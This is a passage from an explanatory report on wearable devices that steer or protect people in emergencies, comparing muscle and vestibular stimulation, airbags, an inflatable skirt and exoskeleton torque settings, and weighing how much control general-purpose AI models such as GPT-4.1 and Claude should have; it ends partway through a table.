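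### Turning a walker by stimulating the thigh

In *Cruise Control for Pedestrians*, Pfeiffer, Dünte and colleagues (2015) steered walkers with electrical muscle stimulation. They placed electrodes over the sartorius, a long thin muscle that crosses the front of the thigh. When the muscle contracts as the leg swings forward, the leg rotates outwards and the foot lands pointing in a new direction. The current is too weak to rotate the leg while its foot is on the ground, and it cannot start a person walking.

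The researchers recruited 18 people aged 18 to 27 and set the current for each leg at the highest comfortable level. The volunteers then walked blindfolded across a small tracking area, and the stimulation began after the third step. One volunteer felt unwell and stopped, the current had no effect on two others, and a technical fault spoiled the data from a fourth. The remaining 14 turned by an average of 15.8° per metre to the left and 15.9° to the right.

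Individual responses varied widely around these averages. At the current level that worked best for each person, one volunteer turned 129° per metre to the left and another turned 0.2°. The median was about 6° to the left and 10° to the right, so a few strong responders account for much of the average. The researchers judged that three of the 14 volunteers turned too little for the system to steer them. They also could not set the turn precisely by adjusting the current, because strong, medium and weak stimulation produced no reliable difference in angle.

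A person who turns at a steady rate walks in a circle:

radius in metres = 180 / (π × degrees turned per metre)

At 15.9° per metre the turning radius is 3.6 m, which is good enough for a park path but far too wide for an emergency at the kerb. The woman walking towards the road in the earlier example is 1.35 m from the strip the car will sweep. To turn parallel to the road before reaching that strip, she needs a radius of 1.35 m or less, which means turning at least 42° per metre. Only one of the 14 volunteers turned that sharply in both directions, and one more did so only to the right. A person with the average response would have turned by about 22° when she entered the car's path. The stimulation would have no effect if she were already standing in the lane.

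In a second study, four men walked two routes through a park, 991 m and 552 m long, with a total of 28 turns. An experimenter followed them and pressed a button to start each turn, so the study tested the steering without automatic obstacle detection. Nobody made a navigation error. One man feared walking into somebody sitting on a small bridge, and the experimenter steered him around the person.

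All four said in interviews that they could change direction or stop whenever they liked. This is plausible because the current was weak, but the researchers had asked them to let the turns happen and did not measure how quickly or reliably they could resist. One tried reading while the system steered him, and another said he paid less attention to his immediate surroundings after a while. A wearer who is reading is still strong enough to resist a wrong turn but may not notice that he needs to. Pfeiffer and colleagues similarly recommended that such a system should reliably detect danger and warn the wearer through a second channel.

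A false turn does very little harm on an empty lawn, but on a narrow pavement it could put the wearer in the road. Badly placed electrodes are another hazard. When they were more than half a centimetre off the muscle, the current sometimes activated the large muscle at the front of the thigh, which held the leg fixed.

### A current behind the ears

Galvanic vestibular stimulation sends a weak current between electrodes behind the ears. The current changes the firing of the nerves from the inner ear's balance organs, so the brain registers a head movement that has not happened. According to Lajoie (2021), people feel their head rotating, mostly as a sideways tilt, and move to counteract it.

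Leg muscles respond to galvanic vestibular stimulation before the body moves. *Short- and medium-latency responses to galvanic vestibular stimulation in human lower limb* (Iles, Baderin and Simon, 2005) puts the main muscle response at 60 to 120 ms. In *Complementary mechanisms for upright balance during walking* (Reimann, Fettrow and colleagues, 2017), nine young adults, one of them a member of the research team, received a current of 0.3 milliamps as they began to walk with their eyes closed. The pressure under the standing foot started to shift at about 247 ms and moved by 2.5 mm, and the next foot landed about 15 mm further towards the side of the fall they felt. Stepping left to catch a fall to the left pushes the body to the right, so the current ends up moving people away from the fall they feel. The researchers deliberately chose a current too small to change the walking direction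 much.

Richard Fitzpatrick and colleagues went further in 2006, as described in Scientific American's *Electrical Current Used to Control Human Walk*. They used an electrical current to steer ten blindfolded volunteers left or right, and in further tests guided a blindfolded walker by radio control along the winding paths of Sydney's botanic gardens. The steering depended on head angle, and when the volunteers held their heads slightly back, the current made them sway and stumble. Neuroscience Research Australia's *How stimulation can control walking and balance* also reports that the current steered people without upsetting their balance in one head position, but tipped them sideways without steering them in another.

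In *Steering Locomotion by Vestibular Perturbation in Room-Scale VR*, Sra (2017) proposed using the current to keep people in virtual-reality headsets from walking into real furniture. Users turn smoothly only when their heads are pitched forward, so Sra designed a scene in which they look down to follow a small cat. Sra expected that a user who looked straight ahead while walking would stumble sideways. This is a serious problem for emergency use, because people tend to look up when they hear a horn or a shout, and the current might then make them stagger instead of turning smoothly.

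Vision also weakens the effect. Steed (2009), in *Locomotor Responses to Galvanic Stimulation of the Vestibular System in Humans*, found that the current hardly changed people's walking path when their eyes were open. *Efficacy of nGVS to improve postural stability in people with bilateral vestibulopathy*, a review of stimulation with electrical noise, also concludes that vision, when available, dominates the control of walking direction. Sighted wearers in daylight therefore resist the steering without trying, which makes it a poor way to keep them off a road. It might work in thick smoke, but a stagger there could be as dangerous as a wrong turn.

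The sensation carries some shared meaning, but far too little to serve as a cue for an urgent instruction. In *Galvanic Vestibular Stimulation in Latent Space*, Liu, Fushimi and Ochiai (2026) asked 16 people to describe 100 patterns of current in their own words and sorted the answers into 15 categories, including a swaying boat, an insect bite, sudden braking, dizziness and nothing noticeable. Descriptions of any one pattern fell into about eight categories on average, compared with about nine when the researchers shuffled the answers at random.

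Lajoie considers galvanic vestibular stimulation (GVS) generally safe, with few and minor adverse effects. The University of Guelph's laboratory procedure *SOP012 GVS* lists dizziness and nausea as possible side effects, though that laboratory had seen them only in people with migraine or cluster headaches. The procedure requires participants to stay until any dizziness has passed, but someone whose device misfires on a staircase may not be able to wait safely.

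### Airbags and an inflatable skirt

An airbag belt or vest uses motion sensors to detect a fall and inflates a cushion over the hips or torso before the wearer lands. It has more time to act than an exoskeleton because it does not need to restore the wearer's balance. In a fall that lasts 0.7 to 1 second, a detector that takes 350 ms leaves 350 to 650 ms for inflation. The designer can also require stronger evidence of a fall, such as a rapid drop, which a clumsy step does not produce. False activations should therefore be rarer, and each would usually just frighten the wearer and require the airbag to be recharged.

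Passive protection, such as an airbag belt or vest, raises fewer questions of authority because it doesn't choose a movement for the wearer. Someone falling by accident doesn't intend to hit the floor, so inflating the airbag doesn't override a decision. But the wearer still falls. A hip belt doesn't protect the wrists or head, and neither a belt nor a vest can move someone out of the way of a car or out of a burning building.

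*FallGown* (Coram, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide skirt of air-filled pouches that buckles to a climbing harness and holds the wearer up instead of cushioning the landing. It leaves the arms free and is designed for older people who avoid dancing or tai chi because they are afraid of falling. The skirt is already in place when the wearer starts to fall, so it has no detection delay and no false activations.

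One member of the research team tested it by leaning slowly in different directions until she or he fell. The results depended on how wide the skirt was:

| Version | Width at the floor | Falls prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pouches | 1.04 m | 0 of 9 |
| 10 pouches | 1.26 m | 4 of 10 |
| 12 pouches | 1.40 m | 9 of 14 |
| 12 pouches and a wheeled frame | 1.40 m | 14 of 15 |

The frame's only failure happened when a wheel came off. These are good results for slow leans by one able-bodied person who expected them. The team has not tested slips, which start with the feet sliding away quickly.

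The protection burdens the wearer all the time. The skirt and harness weigh 6.9 kg, and inflating all the pouches takes about 15 minutes. The researchers estimate from the drag they measured that walking would take 30% more energy on a wooden floor without the frame, and 11% more on tiles with it. The frame also stops the skirt from squeezing through doorways. In a fire the wearer might have to take it off first, which took a healthy young adult 12 seconds and would probably take an older person longer.

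### The means compared

| Means | How soon it takes effect | How strongly it moves the body | Can the wearer resist? | Cost of a false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration or sound | Device delay of 18 to 250 ms, plus 0.2 to 0.6 s for the wearer to react | Not at all by itself | Yes, by ignoring it | A needless sidestep, and less trust next time |
| Thigh stimulation | During the next leg swing | About 16° per metre on average, close to zero for some people | Yes, according to four users, if they notice | A wrong turn |
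| Current behind the ears | Foot pressure shifts after about 250 ms | Weakly with the eyes open | Mostly without trying, if they can see | Possible dizziness, or a stagger |
| Motor at the ankle or hip | Full push about 120 ms after the floor moves, in the fastest boots described earlier | Strongly | Hardly, during a slip | A possible fall |
| Airbag | Before landing | Not at all | No need | A fright and a recharge |
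| FallGown | Already in place | Holds the body up | The wearer can take it off in advance | None, but a constant burden |

### The least forceful means that fits

A sensible rule is to use the least forceful method that can do its job in the time available. Based on the delays added up earlier, a cue is the right choice in the fire and when the car is four seconds away. When the car is 1.8 seconds away, a cue comes slightly too late and thigh stimulation cannot move someone who is standing still, so only a strong force would work. No device described so far can produce enough force to move a person out of a lane.

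For a slip, the rule leads to motors as soon as the wearer's balance is at stake, and here the cost of false activations has to count as well. Let p be the share of activations that are genuine, H the average harm that a genuine one prevents and C the average harm that a false one causes. The device does more good than harm only if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

The hypothetical detector in the previous section gave about 120 false pushes for every fall it had a chance to prevent. If one in 120 of those pushes causes a fall, the motors cause as many falls as they prevent, even if they work perfectly every time someone really is falling. Until detectors improve, an airbag is the better choice for most people who slip only occasionally. People who stumble every few days have more to gain from a motor, and could wear an airbag as a backup.

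The best objection to the rule is that the sum leaves out some of the ways a cue can fail. The cue may arrive too late for some wearers, because the reaction times come from people waiting for a signal with a finger on a button. Someone reading a phone will be slower, so the designer should use the reaction time of a slow, distracted wearer rather than the average.

A cue may also startle. *Impactful Robots* (2022), a paper on warning people before a robot hits them, cites 2019 work by Merryweather and others reporting that startling sounds make the neck muscles contract faster and harder before a blow to the head. Stiffening may protect the neck, but it could hinder somebody who needs to step aside and could also undermine passive protection. Without its frame, the 12-pouch FallGown tipped over when the experimenter stayed rigid but held when they relaxed. A softer sound would startle fewer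 people, but more people would miss it.

The device also can't always start with a cue and use force only if the wearer fails to respond. Suppose the car is 1.8 seconds away. Detection takes 0.3 seconds, waiting for a reaction takes 0.55 and the force then takes another 1.1, for a total of 1.95 seconds, so the car arrives first. When time is that short, the device has to commit to force on detection, before anyone can know whether a cue would have been enough.

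## Setting the timing, strength and duration of a corrective force

Once a device is triggered, nobody has time to adjust its push, so its designer has to decide beforehand when the push starts, how strong it is and how long it lasts. A poor choice can add a second disturbance to the one the device was meant to correct.

### Early and late torque at the ankle

Beck and colleagues gave people the same push early and late to see which helped more. Ten young adults stood on the jerking platform with their arms crossed, but the researchers excluded one from the analysis for crouching in anticipation. The boots began to push at 68 ms in some trials and at 171 ms in others. In the rest, they pulled only hard enough to keep their cables taut. An algorithm adjusted how far the platform jerked to find each person's balance threshold, the distance at which they fell, stepped or uncrossed their arms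 half the time.

Without help, the threshold averaged 23.3 cm. Early torque raised it by 9%, or about 2 cm, while late torque gave no statistically significant benefit (p = 0.128). The researchers had predicted that late torque would help more, because it would add to the body's own response instead of interfering with it.

Early torque acted before the fall had properly begun. Within 150 ms it had moved the pressure under the feet 3.5 cm further forward than usual, which slows a body toppling forwards, and the body's peak speed was 17% lower. Late torque arrived when the body was already moving, and the wearers' own ankle torque peaked 30% lower, so the motors partly replaced the muscles' work.

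A test on nine people cannot rule out a small benefit from late torque. The researchers were also unsure when the force reached the leg, estimating 141 to 171 ms for the late torque. Still, the safest reading is that ankle torque for someone standing still should begin before the ankle's own response at about 130 ms.

This rules out the common method of controlling an exoskeleton by recording the wearer's muscle activity and adding to it. The calf muscle becomes active at about 100 ms. Based on the researchers' estimates, the boots needed another 27 to 54 ms to produce torque after a trigger, so a push triggered by the muscle would begin at roughly 130 to 155 ms at the earliest. Lena Ting, one of the researchers, also concludes that following the muscles will not work for balance in *To Help Recover Balance, Robotic Exoskeletons Have to be Faster* (Stewart, 2023).

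### Why the ankle alone gives the wrong direction

A sensor at the ankle joint seems an obvious alternative. When the platform carries the feet backwards, the body tips forwards and the shin moves closer to the toes. A controller that resists this bending correctly presses the toes down.

The ankle signal becomes misleading once the boots push. Early torque reduced ankle bending by 85% and made the ankle start to straighten about 110 ms sooner, while the body was still moving forwards. From the ankle alone, this straightening looks the same as the body tipping backwards. A controller that resisted it would pull the toes up and speed the fall. Stewart reports that the ankle signal in this experiment would have produced torque in the wrong direction.

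The boots cut the stretch of the wearers' calf muscles by 76%, but the muscles' first burst of activity fell by only 18%. The speed of the centre of mass predicted that burst much better than ankle torque or muscle length did, which suggests that the nervous system uses information from the whole body to produce the response.

*Assisting walking balance using a bio-inspired exoskeleton controller* (Afschrift, van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in walking. A person pulled backwards at the waist presses down less with the toes, since pressing harder would push the body further back. A computer model that used only local signals from the leg predicted that the person would press down more. When the researchers added the speed of the centre of mass, the model correctly predicted less pressure, and its average error in ankle torque fell from 14 to 9 Nm.

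Twelve healthy adults then wore ankle exoskeletons running each version. With the added signal, they drifted 9% less after a push and 18% less after a pull than with the local version. But they drifted about as far with the added signal as when the motors were set to avoid interfering with their movement. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from removing a problem that the local version had created, although the controller with the added signal also saved some muscle effort.

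Measuring the centre of mass required laboratory cameras, which a wearer would not have in everyday life. A newer controller needs only motion sensors on the shins and feet. Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, trained it by trial and error on a simulated person built from about two minutes of recordings of one volunteer. The controller uses the last 200 ms of shin and foot rotation together with its own recent torque commands, so it can presumably distinguish the effect of its own push from the fall.

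It has no separate slip detector or preset push. In five healthy adults whose data were not used in training, torque began 87 ms after the floor moved, and the balance threshold rose by 11.8%, or 2.8 cm. The simulation had predicted a gain of 4%. Underestimating the benefit was a safe error, but an error of that size could as easily be an overestimate.

### Why later help at the hip can still work

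The hip exoskeleton of Monaco and colleagues helped despite its 350 ms detection delay. This is compatible with the result for the boots, because torque at the hip can still change a recovery step that is under way. The people in the boots had to keep their feet still, so the first fifth of a second largely determined whether they kept their balance. The older people and amputees in the hip trial may also have had more to gain, and the researchers judged them by posture, not by how large a slip they could recover from.

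A small experiment on walking also suggests that later hip torque can be useful. *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* compared 46 torque settings in three young adults, with several starting times among them. The top-ranked setting for two of the three included a push that began about 350 ms after the command to the treadmill. (The slip itself started somewhat later than the command.)

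Whether late help appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Cooperative ankle-exoskeleton control can reduce effort to recover balance after unexpected disturbances*, Bayón, Keemink and colleagues (2022) pushed ten healthy walkers forwards at the pelvis and applied ankle torque about 200 ms later. One calf muscle worked about 10% less hard, but the walkers recovered no faster and their margin of stability did not reliably change. The researchers suggest that healthy people use the help to reduce their effort. Saving effort is useful on a long hike, but it does little for someone about to fall unless their muscles are already near their limit.

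### Strength

Kim and colleagues used the same boots and tested two strengths, both with the early timing. When the platform jerked 15 cm, the centre of mass moved an average of 11.1 cm without help, 10.3 cm with a peak torque of 15 Nm and 10.1 cm with 30 Nm. All ten people did better with 15 Nm than with none. When the researchers doubled the torque, five improved further, three stayed about the same and two got worse. Individual changes ranged from 2.6 cm less movement to 1.2 cm more.

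The average therefore doesn't show the result that matters most to a wearer. The researchers also excluded trials in which someone took a step, so the results may leave out bad outcomes where strong torque forced that step.

To see who benefited from the extra torque, Kim and colleagues had each person walk along a beam that narrowed from 4 cm to 2 cm. People who got further tended to benefit less (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that a strong push may act as an additional "disturbance" for someone whose own responses are already well tuned. This is plausible but weakly supported. The test involved ten people, and performance on the beam was one of several explanations the researchers tried, along with height and an estimate of the cortex's contribution.

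The result also needs to be reconciled with the higher balance thresholds that Beck and colleagues found at 30 Nm, in a larger experiment that included the same trials. The size of the disturbance may explain the difference. A 15 cm jerk is well below the 23.3 cm at which people fail half the time, so 30 Nm may be more than is needed at 15 cm but still useful for jerks near that threshold.

If so, the push should grow with the disturbance. Bayón and colleagues built this into their controller:

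torque = 0.43 × M × √(g × l) × e × share of weight on that leg

Here M is body mass, g is gravity, l is the height of the centre of mass and e is how much faster the body is moving than at the same point in recent strides. For a 70 kg person with a centre of mass 0.95 m above the ground, standing on one leg and moving 0.2 metres per second too fast, the torque is about 18 Nm. Halving the excess speed halves the torque. The formula also adjusts for body size, unlike a fixed limit. In Tagliaferri and Kang's trial of the simulation-trained controller, the motors could give everyone at most 16 Nm, and heavier people benefited less.

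Practice might change which strength works best. Kim and colleagues mixed the settings at random, so nobody could get used to one, and they cite other work in which stronger torque did help when people received it on every trial. The random order is probably the more realistic test for an emergency device, because a wearer who slips once a month gets very little practice with the corrective force.

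### Duration

In *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability*, Tagliaferri and Kang varied the strength and duration of the corrective force together. Eight young adults walked on a treadmill that made one foot slip, and a hip exoskeleton pushed the slipping leg backwards. The researchers tested every combination of five strengths and five durations, plus three comparison conditions: the device switched off, no device, and a program designed to save energy in ordinary walking. Each person went through all 28 conditions four times, for a total of 112 slips.

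The torque followed a trapezoid, with a gradual rise, a level stretch and an equally gradual fall:

τ(x) = T × x / (0.2D), for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2D

τ(x) = T, for 0.2D < x < 0.8D

τ(x) = T × [1 − (x − 0.8D) / (0.2D)], for 0.8D ≤ x ≤ D

T is the peak torque, D is the duration and x is the time since the push began. The area under this curve is the angular impulse, the total turning effect that the push delivers. The rise and the fall are triangles, each with an area of ½ × 0.2D × T = 0.1TD. The level part adds 0.6TD:

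angular impulse = 0.1TD + 0.6TD + 0.1TD = 0.8TD

The table applies this to a peak of 10 Nm, chosen for illustration, at three of the durations tested.

| Duration | Time to reach full torque | Rate of rise | Angular impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 30 ms | 333 Nm per second | 1.2 Nm·s |
| 0.6 s | 120 ms | 83 Nm per second | 4.8 Nm·s |
| 1.2 s | 240 ms | 42 Nm per second | 9.6 Nm·s |

The researchers judged stability by the range of whole-body angular momentum, which measures how much the body's parts rotate around its centre of mass. Short, strong pushes made people less stable than they were without the exoskeleton. At the shortest duration, each increase in torque reduced stability. Longer pushes tended to improve stability, and their strength made little difference.

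Tagliaferri and Kang attribute the harm from short pushes to too much angular impulse, which overcorrected the slip and threw the trunk forwards. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands because, by the area formula, the shortest push delivers only an eighth of the impulse of the longest at the same peak torque. However, the short push is also eight times as sudden, and it ends while the body's rotation is still changing. Either of these differences could explain the harm better than the total impulse does.

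The researchers had expected the best duration to match the body's own hip response of about 0.6 seconds. In their fitted surface, it was about 1.1 seconds, with torque at 16% of the hip's maximum. These values are a useful starting point rather than a rule, because even at the higher strengths, duration accounted for only 5 to 8% of the variation between trials, and 1.1 seconds is close to the longest push they tried. A push that long also continues into the next step, which is a drawback if the device has misjudged a normal stride.

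The treadmill's program triggered these pushes, so they began earlier than a real detector could have triggered them. If they began later, the best duration might well be shorter.

### A push that changes direction

A stumble needs a different kind of push, because the foot has to clear an obstacle and then reach forwards. *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton* (Eveld, King and colleagues, 2023) tested a motorised knee brace on three healthy adults, with 5.4 to 6.4 kg of weights on the shin to imitate an impairment. As they walked on a treadmill, a 16 kg steel block tripped the weighted leg. A sensor at the toe detected the contact, and the motor bent the knee for 225 ms and then straightened it for 225 ms, with a peak torque of about 14.5 Nm in each direction. If the foot landed early, the controller went straight to supporting the standing leg.

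The researchers compared ten pairs of trips, each with one trip using stumble assistance and one with the motor off, at nearly the same point in the stride. With assistance, the knee moved further in all ten pairs, the trunk was rotating forwards more slowly at landing in nine, and the foot landed further ahead of the pelvis in eight. But the trunk leaned less in only four. The pairs came from only three people, whom the researchers had chosen because the weights upset their walking and the brace improved it.

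The brace's ordinary walking program did worse than stumble assistance in most comparisons. It moved the knee along a planned path, so it was straightening the leg just as the wearer tried to bend it over the block. The hip exoskeleton's energy-saving program had a similar fault, because its assistance peaked during the hip movement caused by the slip and added to it. By contrast, the ordinary program in Zhu and Yi's knee exoskeleton halved the number of failed recoveries. Designers therefore need to test what their walking program does during a stumble, even if the device is not meant to prevent falls.

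### Why the best setting looks better than it is

In Tagliaferri and Kang's experiment, each person's best hip setting reduced the range of angular momentum by 27.4% compared with wearing no exoskeleton. This figure overestimates the reduction to expect in new trials, because the researchers chose each person's best setting from the same trials they used to measure its effect.

Suppose all 25 combinations of strength and duration worked equally well, and chance alone gave their four-trial averages a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking combination would still appear about 20 points better than it really was. Some of the 27.4% may be real, but only new trials with the chosen setting could show how much.

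The study with 46 settings has the same problem, and for that reason it calls its comparison exploratory. It also checked how stable the choice was by leaving out one of the four repeats and choosing again. The same setting was chosen in seven of 12 attempts and stayed on the shortlist in ten. The choice was therefore better than chance, but four repeats were not enough to identify the best setting conclusively.

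The best settings differed in the location of the torque as well as its strength. One person did best with torque at both hips, another with torque only on the leg that had not slipped, and the third with torque only on the leg that had. For the third person, the motor flexed the hip of the slipping leg, whereas Monaco and colleagues' device extended it. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but they make it risky to give everyone the same settings.

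### A tuning procedure

A designer could reasonably tune a device for one wearer in the following order, with the wearer in a harness throughout.

1. **Measure the wearer's balance without the device, then with it on but idle.** In the stumble experiment, the weighted brace with its motor off made recovery worse than no brace in nearly every comparison. Help from the motor has to make up for that burden before the wearer gains anything.

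2. **Measure when the force reaches the body.** For standing balance, ankle torque that cannot begin before about 130 ms probably isn't worth adding. For a slip in mid-stride, the designer can still try later torque at the hip.

3. **Start low and build up gently.** The 15 Nm that helped all ten people in the boots comes to about 0.2 Nm per kilogram of body weight, which is a sensible first target at the ankle for a healthy young adult. An older or frailer person should start below it, since no one has established a safe level for them. At the hip, a longer and weaker push is a better first choice than a short, strong one.

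4. **Increase the strength in small steps, and stop when the wearer stops improving.** The designer should mix in trials with the motors idle and keep the order random, so that practice does not pass for help. Steps and falls should count as failures and stay in the results.

5. **Compare a few settings, then test the winner on another day.** Few older people could tolerate the 112 or 224 slips that the two hip studies required of each person. Simulation can narrow the choice beforehand. The wearer's opinion helps too, within limits: people in Tagliaferri and Kang's hip experiment could generally tell very good settings from very bad ones, but their ratings often missed the finer differences.

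6. **Deliver the push when nothing is wrong.** The experiments above judged the push on people who really were losing their balance, but in daily life most activations may be false. The designer should therefore try the chosen setting during steady walking, turning and, with extra protection, on stairs. If the wearer has to take a step to recover from the push itself, it is too strong for that person, however well it worked in the slip trials.

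## Deciding what a general-purpose AI model should control

The controllers described so far work from joint angles, accelerations and similar measurements, and none accounts for where the wearer is going or what she is trying to do. A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind a chatbot, can also work from a photograph and a spoken sentence. Two groups have connected such models to people's muscles, and the delays and errors in their systems suggest which parts of an emergency correction a model of this kind could handle.

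### From a spoken request to a moving hand

*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses electrical muscle stimulation to move people through unfamiliar tasks. The wearer has camera glasses and a suit that tracks her pose and contains the electrodes. Suppose she is in Germany, cannot work out how to tilt a window open, and asks for help.

The system sends her request, the camera picture and her location to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which writes a short tutorial for the task. Separate programs identify the object and the hand holding it, because a language model might default to treating her as right-handed. The model then turns the tutorial into specific movements, using a text description of her pose, such as "palm up". Finally, it matches each movement to an entry in a knowledge base of movements that stimulation can produce. An earlier calibration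 on the wearer sets the strength of the current.

Fixed rules then check the result against the limits of human joints. The window handle had to turn 180°, and the model assigned the whole turn to the wrist, which cannot turn that far. The rules pass any excess to the next joint towards the torso, so a 45° turn might become 14° at the wrist and 31° at the elbow. The system reads out what it is about to move and waits for the wearer to agree. It stops if she moves the opposite way, or if nothing has moved after three seconds.

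Ho and colleagues used ablation, removing one part at a time to see what each contributed. They compared the output for 12 tasks with instructions that three of them had written by hand. They scored the differences by adding 6 points for a missing movement, 2 for the wrong joint or side of the body, and 1 for an extra movement.

| Version | Average distance from the handwritten instructions |
|---|---|
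| Full system | 15.4 |
| Without body pose | 24.6 |
| Without picture, location or a specific request | 28.4 |
| Without joint limits and wearer's preferences | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with a list of valid movements | 45.6 |

Removing the joint limits was bound to raise the score, since exceeding a limit adds 2 points. The score is also a rough measure, because there is often more than one good way to move. Still, the simple rules seem to have mattered about as much as the camera picture, and even the full system never matched the experts' instructions perfectly.

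The model can mistake a child-proof bottle for an ordinary one, put steps in the wrong order, choose the wrong hand or add a movement that makes no sense. Given a close-up of a spray can, it generated a shaking movement suited to paint, although the full picture showed a frying pan and cooking oil. When the camera showed a bicycle handlebar and the request was only "help me", it generated instructions to brake. It generated the right movement when the request was for help freeing a shoe from the pedal.

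Ho and colleagues then planted errors like these in five of six tasks and gave them to 12 people. The participants completed 92% of all trials. They worked around the errors unaided in 28% of trials and asked the system to reconsider in about 65%. These results are encouraging for tasks like opening a bottle, but the participants had plenty of time. They used the "repeat" command about 15 times each on average, and the researchers had prepared the instructions beforehand so that nobody had to wait for the model. When the system moved one man's elbow for no reason as he held a camera, he decided that he was meant to look through the viewfinder. A wearer in an emergency might explain away a wrong movement just as readily, with no chance to have the instruction repeated.

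MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* is a much simpler system. According to Min's *What if AI could move your hand?*, students built the prototype in 48 hours at a hackathon and showed it guiding people to wave, play piano notes and make an "OK" sign. The system sends the view from a head-mounted camera and a spoken request to Anthropic's Claude through its API. The model chooses a finger or wrist movement, and a small circuit board switches the current on and off. The Human Operator team presents the system as a tool for learning, and its project page gives no figure for the delay.

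### The delay against the time budget

Ho and colleagues' full system took an average of 23.6 seconds to generate its instructions because it calls the model three times over the internet. GPT-4.1 with the list of movements took 7.2 seconds with one call. Both are too slow for a slip, which is over in a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 328 m in 23.6 seconds and 100 m in 7.2 seconds, so the device would have to identify the dangerous car from even farther away to leave the wearer time to move. In the earlier fire example, a 23.6-second delay would still leave the wearer about 106 seconds to spare.

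Neither system was meant for emergencies. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that did not need fast reactions, and Pedro Lopes, who supervised the work, told the University of Chicago that it is "more a superhero suit" for the laboratory than something to wear every day. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably be faster and make fewer mistakes. But it would have to be more than 20 times faster to produce an instruction before a slip was over, and even then the wearer would have no time to approve it.

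### A small controller for the last second

Robot builders have the same problem and often solve it by splitting the work between slow and fast systems. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with a slow layer that interprets the scene and the instructions, a faster one that sets joint positions 200 times a second, and a third that runs 1,000 times a second to maintain balance. *ZeroWBC* (2026) describes its large model's delay of nearly 400 ms as too long for feedback control. The model instead plans the whole movement once, and a fast controller carries it out.

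For a wearable device, the equivalent is a small controller that detects the slip and applies the force, using a few sensors on the body and settings that engineers have tested. The large model works seconds or minutes ahead. It can report that the ground is icy, that the wearer is approaching a road, or that she said she is trying to catch a bus on the other side.

This could do a lot about false activations, because slips are much more common in some places than in others. Suppose a wearer takes 300,000 steps in a winter month, 3,000 of them on ice, and slips three times, always on the ice. A detector that catches every slip and activates falsely once per 10,000 steps gives her three useful pushes and 30 false ones. Now suppose the large model switches the detector on only when it recognises ice, and that it classifies 96% of icy steps and 96% of other steps correctly:

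Icy steps with the detector on: 3,000 × 0.96 = 2,880

Other steps with the detector on: 297,000 × 0.04 = 11,880

False activations: (2,880 + 11,880) / 10,000 ≈ 1.5

Slips caught: 3 × 0.96 ≈ 2.9

The share of activations that are false drops from 91% to about a third without any improvement in the slip detector. However, the device would miss a slip on a wet kitchen floor. A less drastic version would leave the detector on everywhere but require stronger evidence of a slip before activating the device away from ice.

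The 96% is optimistic for ice. It is close to the 96.3% that Sarkar, Bachhar and Arora (2026) achieved in *Tread* when they used a chest camera to classify the terrain ahead of a walker. Their system anticipated terrain changes by 1.46 seconds on average, enough time to change a setting before the foot lands. But black ice can look like wet tarmac, and *CART* (2026), which adapts walking robots to terrain, warns that appearance alone is often misleading.

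Knowing the surface helps a walking robot. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025), a four-legged robot slipped and failed on an oiled board when its controller assumed constant friction, but stayed stable when the controller adjusted its force limits using a camera-based friction estimate. A specialised network produced that estimate. A general-purpose model is more useful for things that nobody can list in advance, such as a handwritten warning sign or the wearer's reason for hurrying.

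### Settings or code

*A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lets a large language model control only three settings on a motorised arm. The model uses a description of the object to be carried to choose each setting: follow the wearer or assist her, gently or firmly, slowly or fast. There are at most eight combinations, so a tester can try them all. If the wearer drops a bottle, a separate detector detects the unusual movement and the arm goes back to following her while the language model makes a new plan.

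In a test with 195 household items, most of the model's errors were needlessly slow settings for harmless things such as cereal boxes. Moving too slowly is a safe error for an arm carrying a cup, but a slip controller has no equally safe setting, because one that holds back its help will let some people fall.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, where language models wrote the control code for an elbow exoskeleton. A local program ran the code at a target rate of 1,000 cycles a second, and the models revised it between trials using muscle recordings and the wearer's comments. The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. After one round of revision, he could complete all three lifting tasks with code from each of five models. But the first code from three of the models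 had stopped him from lowering a dumbbell properly. Some code made the exoskeleton push before he had grasped the load, and one revised version kept it pushing after he had dropped a bag of water.

To limit the damage, the local program capped the torque at 9 Nm and its rate of change at 55 Nm per second, and tried to cut the torque to zero if it detected a fault. A wrong push would build gradually, but it would still reach full strength in 164 ms. Limits this strict would also rule out a slip correction. The motorised boots described earlier reached 30 Nm in 50 ms, about 11 times the permitted rate. An emergency device needs looser limits, which give less protection against faulty code, so its large model should choose among tested settings and not change the code.

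### When the context is wrong

A tested controller can still do the wrong thing if it receives the wrong setting. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review of powered leg devices, warns that misidentifying the wearer's activity can at worst cause a "catastrophic loss of balance". The danger is greatest when the controller confuses very different activities, such as level walking and going down stairs. It also depends on when in the stride the error occurs and how much it changes the work the motor does.

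A large model's correct description can also be lost before it reaches the fast controller. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot on a 10.1 km hike in the Swiss Alps. A large model named the things in view and gave them risk values, a second program marked them on the camera image, and fast controllers moved the legs. The robot was autonomous 96.7% of the time. But at a construction site, the large model identified a fence, the second program failed to mark it correctly, and the robot walked into it.

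Descriptions also go out of date. Ho and colleagues' system takes 23.6 seconds, and a wearer walking at 1.25 metres per second covers about 30 metres in that time, so a description of the pavement would arrive when she was on a different stretch. Each setting should therefore apply to a particular place or expire within seconds, after which the controller returns to its default. The table applies this approach to the three kinds of context.

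| Context | What the large model may change | What happens if it is wrong | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
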